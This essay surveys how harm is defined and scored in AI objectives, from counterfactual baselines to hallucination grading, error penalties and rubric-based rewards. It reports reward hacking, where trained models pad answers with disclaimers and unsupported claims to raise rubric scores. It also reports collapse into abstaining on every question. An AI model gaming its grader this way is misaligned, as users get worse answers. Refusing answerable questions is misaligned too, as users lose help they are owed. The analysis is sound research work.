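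Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful when its expected utility is lower than that of the standard treatment. Trials can estimate that difference, and the resulting rankings are never circular. But this definition cannot distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2. It also depends heavily on the numbers chosen for each outcome. Sawant and Stensrud give two scales that put the six tuberculosis outcomes in the same order but rank the three options in opposite orders.

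Some philosophers doubt that there is always a fact about what would have happened. In *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, Peet and Pitcovski (2022) argue that if physical processes involve chance, the standard treatment of counterfactuals leaves it indeterminate whether any event is terribly harmful, highly beneficial or somewhere in between. In a paper summarised in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh argues that in most standard cases of harm it is neither true nor false that the victim would otherwise have been better off. A designer can avoid part of this difficulty by using probabilities, although these still have to come from a model. A 70% chance that a patient would have recovered is enough to calculate an expected harm, even if there is no fact about whether she would have.

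An AI system's own estimate of harm is also hard to check. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves a bound on how much an observer can infer from a system's behaviour about the harm it expects its decisions to cause. Because the bound is tight, the observer can infer that expectation from behaviour alone only approximately, not exactly.

### Choosing the baseline

Suppose Alice could give Bob a set of golf clubs but keeps them. She has failed to benefit him but hasn't harmed him, yet a simple comparison implies harm because he would have been better off with the clubs. Richens and colleagues avoid this by measuring harm against a default action, which here is to give nothing. If Alice is instead a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand over the clubs, and keeping them harms him. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) makes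 the same point with a customer who leaves no tip. This plausibly harms a waiter in the United States, where he depends on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects them.

The baseline therefore reflects a judgement about what people can expect from one another, which comes from neither the score nor the causal model. Beckers and colleagues object that a default action can hide real harm. If a doctor follows the guidelines and a patient dies of a rare allergic reaction, the doctor's action was the default, so the formula gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a point of comparison, so one can just as well compare the treatment with no treatment. This is a fair answer for someone assessing a single death, but a training objective needs a baseline before anything has happened. A rough lift that makes the patient miss her exercises harms her compared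 with the slow lift, but might count as a pure benefit compared with leaving her in bed all day.

### When another cause would have done the same damage

Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so if we simply compare this with what would have happened without Alice's theft, she did not harm him. Richens and colleagues instead imagine that Alice did not steal the clubs but Eve still acted as she actually did. Eve stole nothing, so Bob would have kept his clubs, and on this comparison Alice harmed him.

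Whoever applies the formula still has to decide when to hold other people's behaviour fixed. Richens and colleagues describe one case in which a thief takes $1 from Bob and thereby stops another thief from taking $2, and another in which Alice shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal model. If the other person's behaviour is held fixed, both acts are harmful, and otherwise neither is. They judge that the thief harmed Bob but that Alice did not harm the captive, so they apply a different calculation to each case. They see the two calculations as answers to different questions about harm, but the formula does not determine which question matters.

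In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman instead defends a fixed baseline, comparing how the person fares with how they would have fared if the agent had done nothing. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, reply that this fails when an agent does several things at once. Suppose a nurse presses on a patient's wound with one hand and steals his watch with the other. If she had done nothing, he would have bled to death, so the theft does not count as a harm by this baseline.

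Beckers and colleagues define harm using a default level of utility instead of a default action. Utilities run from 0 to 1, so none is negative. An act harms a person if her utility ends up below the default level and the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. Their test of causation allows holding other facts fixed, so Alice's theft counts as a harm.

They apply this to a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path. The self-driving car swerves into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, whose utility is 0.5. Hitting the stationary car would have given him 0, and no injury would have given him 1. If the default is 1, the swerve harmed him, but it was not a "strict harm", because the only alternative was worse. Bob insists that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. If the model includes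 that option and he is right about his driving, the swerve was a strict harm. The definition shows that the dispute is about which options the car had, but it cannot settle it.

In one counterexample from Richens and colleagues, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. A second sniper would have shot him if the officer had attempted a rescue. The soldier dies either way, but a rescue would have saved him if we hold fixed that the second sniper did not fire, so the officer's decision counts as a harm. In another, Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve replaces it out of pity. Bob ends up no worse off than the obvious default, so the theft does not count as a harm.

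*Quantifying Harm* (2022) bases a numerical measure of harm on the same idea of causation. Richens and colleagues explain that the measure compares each patient's outcome with the best available alternative, so treatment 1 no longer counts as harmless. By their figures, 16% of patients die on treatment 1 but would have survived on treatment 2. This standard treats a less effective medicine as a harmful one, though it might be right for a doctor who could see each patient's traits in advance.

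### People who would not otherwise exist

A person's life can't be compared with the life they would otherwise have had if they would otherwise not have existed. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’* describes Jimmy, who has a painful, untreatable condition that he could not have been born without. There is no healthier life that he would otherwise have had.

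In *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, Harman (2004) discusses a lax policy on radioactive waste that will cause burns, deformities and early deaths from cancer. The policy also changes where people work and whom they meet, so the people it injures would never have existed without it. Harman argues that it still harms them, because an action harms a person if it causes her pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, whether or not she would otherwise have existed.

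One objection is that a surgeon who removes a swollen appendix also causes pain and damage. Harman accepts that the surgeon harms the patient, but says the operation is permissible because the patient would otherwise suffer more and die. The waste policy can't be justified in this way. The people it creates enjoy benefits, but a safer policy would lead to other people with similar benefits and without the injuries.

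Another objection is that "bad for her" always means "worse for her than something else". Harman replies that we can compare her condition with life in a healthy bodily state instead of with what would have happened. Harm is then a difference between two scores again. If a healthy day scores 20 and Jimmy's scores 12, his condition harms him by 8, even though both scores are positive. A score that counts only goods could give that result only if his pain deprived him of some of those goods.

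In *Harm and Its Moral Significance* (2012), Shiffrin adds that comparative accounts treat harm and benefit symmetrically, and so have difficulty explaining why preventing harm seems to matter more than providing even a larger benefit. The weight λ can build that priority into a decision, but this leaves the priority unexplained.

Accounts on which only bad states are harms have difficulty explaining how the theft harms the lottery winner, who is well off even after it. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh proposes that a person is harmed if she is worse off or badly off, which covers both the lottery winner and Jimmy. A designer who adopted this view could calculate the lottery winner's loss from a goods-only score, a baseline and a causal model. For Jimmy, the designer would need a score that falls when he is in pain and a level below which a life counts as going badly.

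## Scoring a wrong answer the same as no answer

If someone asks a language model for the highest safe dose of a painkiller, an answer that is double the true limit could injure her, while "I don't know" will probably send her to a pharmacist. Most of the tests that developers use to compare models give both replies 0 points and a correct answer 1 point.

Scoring a wrong answer the same as no answer is a goods-only specification with one good, correctness. It produces the same scores as a rule that subtracts points for errors and then sets every negative score to zero. Rice's view that false beliefs are not bad in themselves would not justify this grading, because a false belief about a dose can lead to something that is bad in itself.

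### Why guessing pays

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models that hallucinate to students sitting an exam that takes off no marks for wrong answers. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing has an expected score of about 0.003, while "I don't know" scores 0. Under this scoring, abstaining is never the best reply to any question, whatever the model believes about the answer, because at least one answer must have some chance of being right.

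Kalai and colleagues trace the false statements to pretraining rather than to grading. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but binary grading gives no credit for doing so.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" surveys ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software). Nine mark each answer right or wrong and give "I don't know" zero, the same as a wrong answer. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies from 1 to 10, and the rating instructions may place an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

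*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all the questions and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower than o4-mini's.

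Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores, though a benchmark is not a reward function. Many also train models directly on a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a pilot study for *KARL* (2026), a method for teaching models when to abstain, this reward improved accuracy but eliminated abstention.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering has an expected score of p − λ(1 − p). This is above zero when

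p > λ/(1 + λ).

A larger penalty therefore means a model must be more confident for answering to be worthwhile. The same rule can be written without negative numbers by adding λ to all three scores and dividing by 1 + λ, which gives 1 for a correct answer, λ/(1 + λ) for abstaining and 0 for an error.

| Penalty λ | Answering pays when confidence exceeds | Equivalent scores for right, abstaining, wrong |
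|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1, 0.75, 0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1, 0.9, 0 |

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It is sure of 60 answers, all correct, and has a one in four chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it guesses, it can expect 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Binary grading, which gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or no answer, gives it 70 points for guessing and 60 for abstaining when unsure. If each wrong answer instead loses 1 point, guessing earns 70 − 30 = 40 and abstaining still earns 60. If a right answer scores 1, no answer 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, guessing earns 70 and abstaining earns 60 + 20 = 80. The last two schemes favour abstaining, although only the one that deducts points uses negative scores.

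*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses another version of the rule. With a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15, a wrong answer loses 0.85 and abstaining earns 0. All of these schemes score a correct answer above abstaining and abstaining above a wrong answer, and the relative sizes of the two gaps set the threshold. Binary grading gives abstaining and a wrong answer the same score.

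Scoring a wrong answer the same as no answer affects training as well as testing. *TruthRL* (2025) considers a group of two replies to the same question, an abstention and a hallucination. Binary rewards give both replies 0, so GRPO favours neither. Rewarding the abstention with 0 and the hallucination with −1 gives them advantages of +1 and −1, and rewards of 0.5 and 0 give the same advantages.

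### Training with a penalty for errors

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, call this kind of training Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 80,000 logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. They repeated the training with six different penalties, changing little else.

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%. These models abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones, so they were not abstaining at random. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on everything.

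The run with a penalty of 10 had nearly the same result. Around step 80 of training, the model abstained on 97% of easy puzzles. By step 300, it still abstained on more than 95% of hard puzzles but on only 10% of easy ones, so it had evidently not forgotten how to solve the easy ones.

None of these models was best for every purpose. The model trained without a penalty scored 0.837 points per puzzle when errors carried no penalty. When each error subtracted 20 points, it scored −2.36, while the model trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.559.

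The drawbacks are easier to see on harder questions. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and left 87.6% of answers correct, about one percentage point fewer than without a penalty. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of problems and got about 63% right. Perhaps three-quarters of those abstentions replaced answers that would have been correct. Abstaining may still have been reasonable, because a penalty of 10 makes answering worthwhile only above 91% confidence.

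Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, instead fixed the rewards at 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward r for "I don't know". Answering has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" when p is above (1 + r)/2. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on medical exam questions with four possible answers and an added "I don't know" option.

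| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even confidence | Granite: right / wrong / abstained (%) | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 |

A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a reward of −0.5 makes abstaining pointless, and neither model abstained.

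Granite's total abstention in the last row shows that a model can become useless while losing very little reward. Granite earns 0.3 per question by abstaining on every question, and it would have earned about 0.15 − 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.78 = 0.32 if it had answered as it did in the row above. Answering the few questions it could answer reliably would have added little reward.

Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions. This understates the loss for Qwen. Before training, with the "I don't know" option available, Qwen answered 65.4% of questions correctly and 27.3% incorrectly. Training with the reward of 0.3 reduced wrong answers by 17 percentage points and correct answers by about as much. The test set contained only around 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

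*KARL* offers an explanation for the collapse into abstention. Most of the groups of answers from which a model learns when to abstain contain only errors and abstentions, and in those groups abstaining always gets the higher reward. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and training on that question stops.

Too little abstention at the start causes the opposite problem. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time before training, so it had almost no abstentions to reward, and after training it never abstained. Jha and colleagues then taught it to abstain first, using examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". After further training with rewards, wrong answers had fallen from 54% to 26%, but correct answers had also fallen, from 46% to 35%.

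### Counting "I don't know" as a success

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) reduced hallucinations with a reward that is never negative. A second language model compares each reply with documents from the web. The reply earns 0 if anything in it contradicts the documents and 1 otherwise. A correct answer therefore earns 1, and so does "I don't know".

Ordinary binary grading scores only correctness, so a wrong answer gets the same score as no answer. This reward instead scores freedom from error, which gives silence the same score as a correct answer. It is not a goods-only specification, because the grader has to look for false statements.

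The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on GPQA and on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Before training, the model rarely abstained.

| | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Accuracy on questions it attempted | 22.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 60.9% |

After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. The number of correct answers fell by less than 15% on each test. When Chen and colleagues told the model to guess anyway, its accuracy was slightly higher than before training, so it had not lost the knowledge. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

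The reward alone would not produce these results. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns an expected reward of p and abstaining always earns 1, so answering breaks even only at 100% confidence. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would earn the maximum reward.

What prevents this is a term that limits how far the model can drift from its starting point. Training maximises

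expected reward − β × KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities of the model's replies have changed, and β sets how much each unit of change costs. The cheapest way to earn a high reward is then to keep the correct answers that the model already gives and replace only the wrong ones.

The policy that exactly maximises this objective multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's reward, then scales the results to add up to 1. When β is small, wrong replies almost disappear, while correct replies and abstentions keep their original ratio. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, answers it wrongly 60% of the time and says "I don't know" 10% of the time. The new probabilities are about 75%, 0% and 25%. If it was originally correct 2% of the time and abstained 10%, they are about 17%,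 0% and 83%. How often the new model answers therefore depends on the original model, not on the reward. A real model can't achieve this exactly on questions outside its training data, because it can't reliably identify which of its replies are wrong.

The method therefore needs a model that already sometimes abstains and a large enough β. When β was too small, the model learned to give very short, uninformative replies, which contained few errors because they said little. Raising β from 0.001 to 0.003 prevented this. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if performance on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

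### Penalties stated only in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping existing benchmarks but stating a penalty for wrong answers in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. Some human exams, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. When a benchmark doesn't state the penalty, whether a cautious or a bold model does best depends on what the penalty is. If each question states it, one model could adjust to any penalty.

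Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to test Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with and without a stated penalty for wrong answers. They also tried a simple remedy for hallucination, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Without a stated penalty, the remedy reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The remedy improved every model's score at every stated penalty.

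The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the remedy, all four had negative scores when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

Mohamadi and colleagues found that stated penalties had even less effect on 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, answering school mathematics, medical and science questions. They set penalties from 1 to 100 points per wrong answer and told the models they could abstain. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. This may be reasonable at the lower penalties, because a model that is right 90% of the time gains by answering most questions when an error loses 1 or 5 points. At a penalty of 100, answering everything at that accuracy scores an average of 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points per question, compared with 0 for abstaining.

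Wording may explain part of the difference between these studies. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt that worked for GPT-4o mostly failed with Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the stated threshold reached 80%. With 13 of the 20 paraphrases of the prompt that were tested, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%.

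Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the wording from that of the penalty. The main experiment tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. A researcher who tested only one threshold could easily have concluded that the models were responding to the penalty.

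The models judged their own accuracy poorly, but they also largely ignored the threshold when Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks at how models decide whether to answer without a stated penalty. It compares each model's tendency to begin an answer with its tendency to begin an abstention, across ten models and three sets of questions. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions and towards abstaining on about 32% of the answerable ones. A general push towards caution would therefore make mistaken abstentions more common.

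Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the activity of the few model components that most affected whether a model answered or abstained. The classifier chose correctly 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own tendencies, and cut wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. This suggests that some hallucinations occur because models fail to use information they contain, and that training might correct this.

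Training one model to follow a penalty for wrong answers stated in its prompt has so far worked less well than training a separate model for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with prompts that stated penalties between 0 and 10. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points over that range, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average, did slightly better overall than the model trained with varying penalties.

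### Errors of different sizes

The lowest score a three-valued reward can give is still −λ, so a reply that gives a wrong birthday scores the same as one that gives a fatal dose. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that dividing replies into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" ignores the size of an error. They think the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. In the later paper, they note that inventing the meaning of an acronym is less harmful than inventing the capacity of a lift, and that overstating the capacity is worse than some other mistakes.

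Penalizing errors according to their severity can change whether a model should answer or abstain. Suppose that a model has a 90% chance of giving the right capacity, a 9% chance of understating it and a 1% chance of overstating it by a dangerous amount. A right answer scores 1 and abstaining scores 0. If every error loses 1 point, answering has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the model should answer. If an understatement loses 1 point and a dangerous overstatement loses 99, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.09 − 0.99 = −0.18, so the model should abstain even though it is 90% sure.

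## What optimisation does to harms the reward leaves out

A reward that leaves out a harm gives a system no reason to cause that harm for its own sake. The care robot wrenches the patient's shoulder only because lifting gently takes time it could spend earning points for conversation. How bad the omitted property can get largely determines how severe this kind of damage can be.

### A model with omitted attributes

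Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy for the person's utility U includes only J of them (J < L). U rises with every attribute, so a harm appears in the model as a very low level of something desirable, such as comfort, and not as a separate quantity.

Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. The function C rises with every attribute, so when C(s) = 0, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy rises with every attribute it mentions, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase the proxy until it reaches its maximum, or indefinitely if it has none.

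By Theorem 1, if the state of the world settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not have settled. The argument doesn't depend on how much the person values the omitted attribute.

This outcome is not always bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the person's own best plan might also leave that attribute at its minimum. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the outcome must be bad. It requires that, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact. Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u.

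If this condition holds, then for any utility level u, any incomplete proxy and any attribute it omits, there is a number B such that full optimisation drives true utility to u or lower whenever the omitted attribute's floor is below B. If the proxy rises and falls on its way up, utility may recover at times, but it keeps returning to u or lower. Because u can be as low as one likes, a low enough floor allows unlimited damage. Conversely, if the condition fails, someone could construct an incomplete proxy that the robot can maximise while true utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

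The condition fails easily. For example, if utility is x + y, resources require x + y ≤ 10, and the proxy is x, the robot can trade y for x forever without losing utility, because the total stays at 10. Serious damage requires trade-offs that get worse as they continue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition holds if utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources never rises and shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

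The condition also fails if true utility has a lower limit, so the guarantee of unlimited damage applies only where true utility can fall without limit.

### How low the omitted attribute can fall

Suppose that the care robot divides ten units of effort between finishing tasks, x, and handling the patient gently, y. Its limit is x + y ≤ 10, and true utility is

U = −e^(−x) − e^(−y).

This satisfies the conditions for Theorem 2. At y = 0 the robot does nothing for the patient's comfort, and below zero it saves effort by hurting her. The best division is five units each, with a utility of about −0.01. If the proxy is x alone, the robot lowers y to its minimum.

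| Lowest possible y | Score (x) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | −0.14 |
| 0 | 10 | −1.00 |
| −2 | 12 | −7.39 |
| −5 | 15 | −148.41 |
| −10 | 20 | −22,026 |

If the worst that can happen is an absence of comfort, leaving comfort out of the score makes the patient worse off by about 1. If the robot can go on to cause pain, down to −5, she is worse off by about 148. The extra five units of x the robot gains this way are worth less than 0.0001 to her, since she already had ten. The score rises from 10 to 15, so a designer who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

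The exact figures depend on the exponential. If utility instead fell linearly for y below zero, with the same slope as at zero, the loss at −5 would be about 6. This is still several times the loss from absence, but far smaller than under the exponential.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, optimising an incomplete proxy reduces the omitted attributes to zero but no further. A platform recommends content, and its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, which represents users' limited attention. The best result is 5 for each, or 20 in total. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement, those two end at about 7.1 each and the others at 0, for a total of about 14.1. Pushing wellbeing below zero would not help the proxy, because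 a negative level uses as much attention as a positive level of the same size. This would not hold on a platform where angrier users clicked more advertisements, because lowering wellbeing could then raise revenue.

In the same example, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. A short trial could therefore show a real benefit from a proxy that later does harm.

In the model, every omitted attribute competes with the scored ones for resources. This is not always true of real tasks. For example, the patient-rolling robot completed fewer rolls, not more, once its reward no longer penalised bending the spine.

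One remedy in the paper needs no negative term. The designer keeps changing which attributes the score includes, choosing those where an extra unit of resources would do the most good. At x = 8 and y = 2, an extra unit of y is worth about 0.13 and an extra unit of x about 0.0003, so the designer would switch the score from x to y. This reliably improves matters if the robot wastes no resources and moves slowly compared with the designer's updates. If the robot can waste resources, it might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a scored one, and the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Even if the robot meets both conditions, the designer has to monitor every attribute, including those the score omits.

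### Scoring answers against a rubric

Developers increasingly train language models with scores that list desirable properties one by one. For questions without a single right answer, they write a rubric for each prompt, and another model acts as the grader and checks each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a general formula for the resulting reward. Criterion k has a weight wₖ, which is positive for a desirable property and negative for a fault. The grader sets gₖ to 1 if the answer has the property or fault and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

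R = [Σ wₖgₖ over desirable properties + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) over faults] / Σ |wₖ| over all criteria.

The reward always lies between 0 and 1, so it is never negative. But it doesn't score only desirable properties, because an answer earns credit for each fault it avoids.

Suppose a rubric for someone with chest pain gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 6 for explaining the likely cause, and −8 for recommending a drug that would make the condition worse. An answer that explains the cause and recommends the drug scores 6/24 = 0.25. A blank answer avoids the one listed fault and scores 8/24, or about 0.33.

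HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, uses negative points more directly. The grader adds the points for every criterion that applies, including negative ones, and divides the sum by the total positive points available. The harmful answer now scores (6 − 8)/16 = −0.125, and the blank answer scores 0.

For any single question, the two methods rank answers in the same order, because giving credit for avoiding a fault, instead of subtracting points for it, only shifts and rescales the scores. If the rubric has P positive points and N negative ones, a HealthBench score of s becomes (Ps + N)/(P + N). The order can change when scores are averaged over many questions. The conversion shrinks the gaps between answers by a factor of P/(P + N), which is two-thirds in the chest pain example, so questions with many possible penalties count for less. When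 Mahmoud and colleagues converted the scores of one model at 11 stages of training, the order of the stages did not change, but the untrained model's score rose from 0.212 to 0.474 although its answers were the same.

Clipping each answer's score to between 0 and 1 does more damage, because the harmful answer about chest pain and the blank one then both score 0. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a standard training reward that subtracts penalties as HealthBench does but then clips the score to this range. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) also clip each answer's rubric score before using it in training.

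Clipping only the average over many questions loses much less than clipping each score. If a model scores 0.6 on one question and −0.4 on another, its average is 0.1, which needs no clipping. If each score is clipped first, the scores become 0.6 and 0 and the average rises to 0.3, so the harm in the second answer no longer counts against the first.

### Things to include and things to avoid

A formula that can penalise faults makes little difference if few criteria describe those faults. In the data that Mahmoud and colleagues used for training, every weight is positive. The criteria address faults only by rewarding their absence, for example by giving points to an answer that contains no medically incorrect statements.

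A language model classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which an answer meets by avoiding errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%, and the model could not classify the rest. Criteria for specific factual statements carried nearly half of the total weight. Criteria for safety disclaimers carried 8.4% and count as presence-based, because an answer earns the points by including the disclaimer, whether or not the rest of its advice is safe.

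Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical rubrics with a fairly reliable grader. The share of presence-based criteria that its answers met, weighted by points, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Within the absence-based group, answers did slightly better on criteria that required checking whether statements were true, but 6.3 percentage points worse on criteria that ruled out particular content.

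Three stronger models then compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before training. When given the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the earlier answers on 78.4%. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
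| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved, and it is the quality that presence-based criteria measure most directly. Safety disclaimers gained more than any other type of criterion, rising from 25.6% to 60.4%, but the safety rating fell slightly.

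The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When the model met more presence-based criteria on a given prompt, it also tended to make more factual claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false ones (0.20). The proportion of false claims was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01). This suggests that the answers contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. Adding a false sentence alongside a required one does not lower the reward unless some criterion covers it.

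Mahmoud and colleagues caution that these patterns are correlational and do not show that the shortage of absence-based criteria caused the decline. They ran each training configuration only once, and the judges were language models, which may share blind spots with the grader.

On HealthBench, where absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight, the trained model's overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts. HealthBench's more balanced rubrics can't explain the smaller drop, because the same model answered both sets of questions and had not trained on those rubrics. Testing their effect would require training otherwise identical models with and without criteria for faults.

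### Why faults are hard to list

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Rubrics as Rewards*. A language model with access to good reference answers wrote the rubrics and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a "pitfall", meaning a common or serious mistake. The researchers then trained a small model on medical conversations and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench. The model scored 37.2% whether it was trained with the full rubrics or with the pitfalls removed. Training with only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the other criteria did matter.

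Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls were not good enough to help, because writing a useful one requires predicting the mistakes a model is likely to make, which often takes human intuition and expertise. Mahmoud and colleagues make a related point about rubrics in general. It is much harder to list all the ways an answer could be misleading, overconfident or subtly false than to list the facts it should contain.

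An example from Gunjal and colleagues' medical data shows how a pitfall can miss the main danger. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood over the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with only about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric gives 5 points for the formula, 5 for recommending about 150 units and 3 for using the patient's data correctly, among other criteria. The pitfall subtracts 1 point if an answer gives the full amount without mentioning the risk.

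An answer that applies the formula to the patient's data and recommends all 780 units therefore earns 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 points, while "ask a specialist" earns none. If the dangerous answer also mentions the risk, it avoids the pitfall and earns 8. The rubric treats the overdose mostly as a failure to recommend the right dose, and the only penalty is for leaving out a warning. (In training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced these points with a fixed weight for each label, but the dangerous answer would still score higher.)

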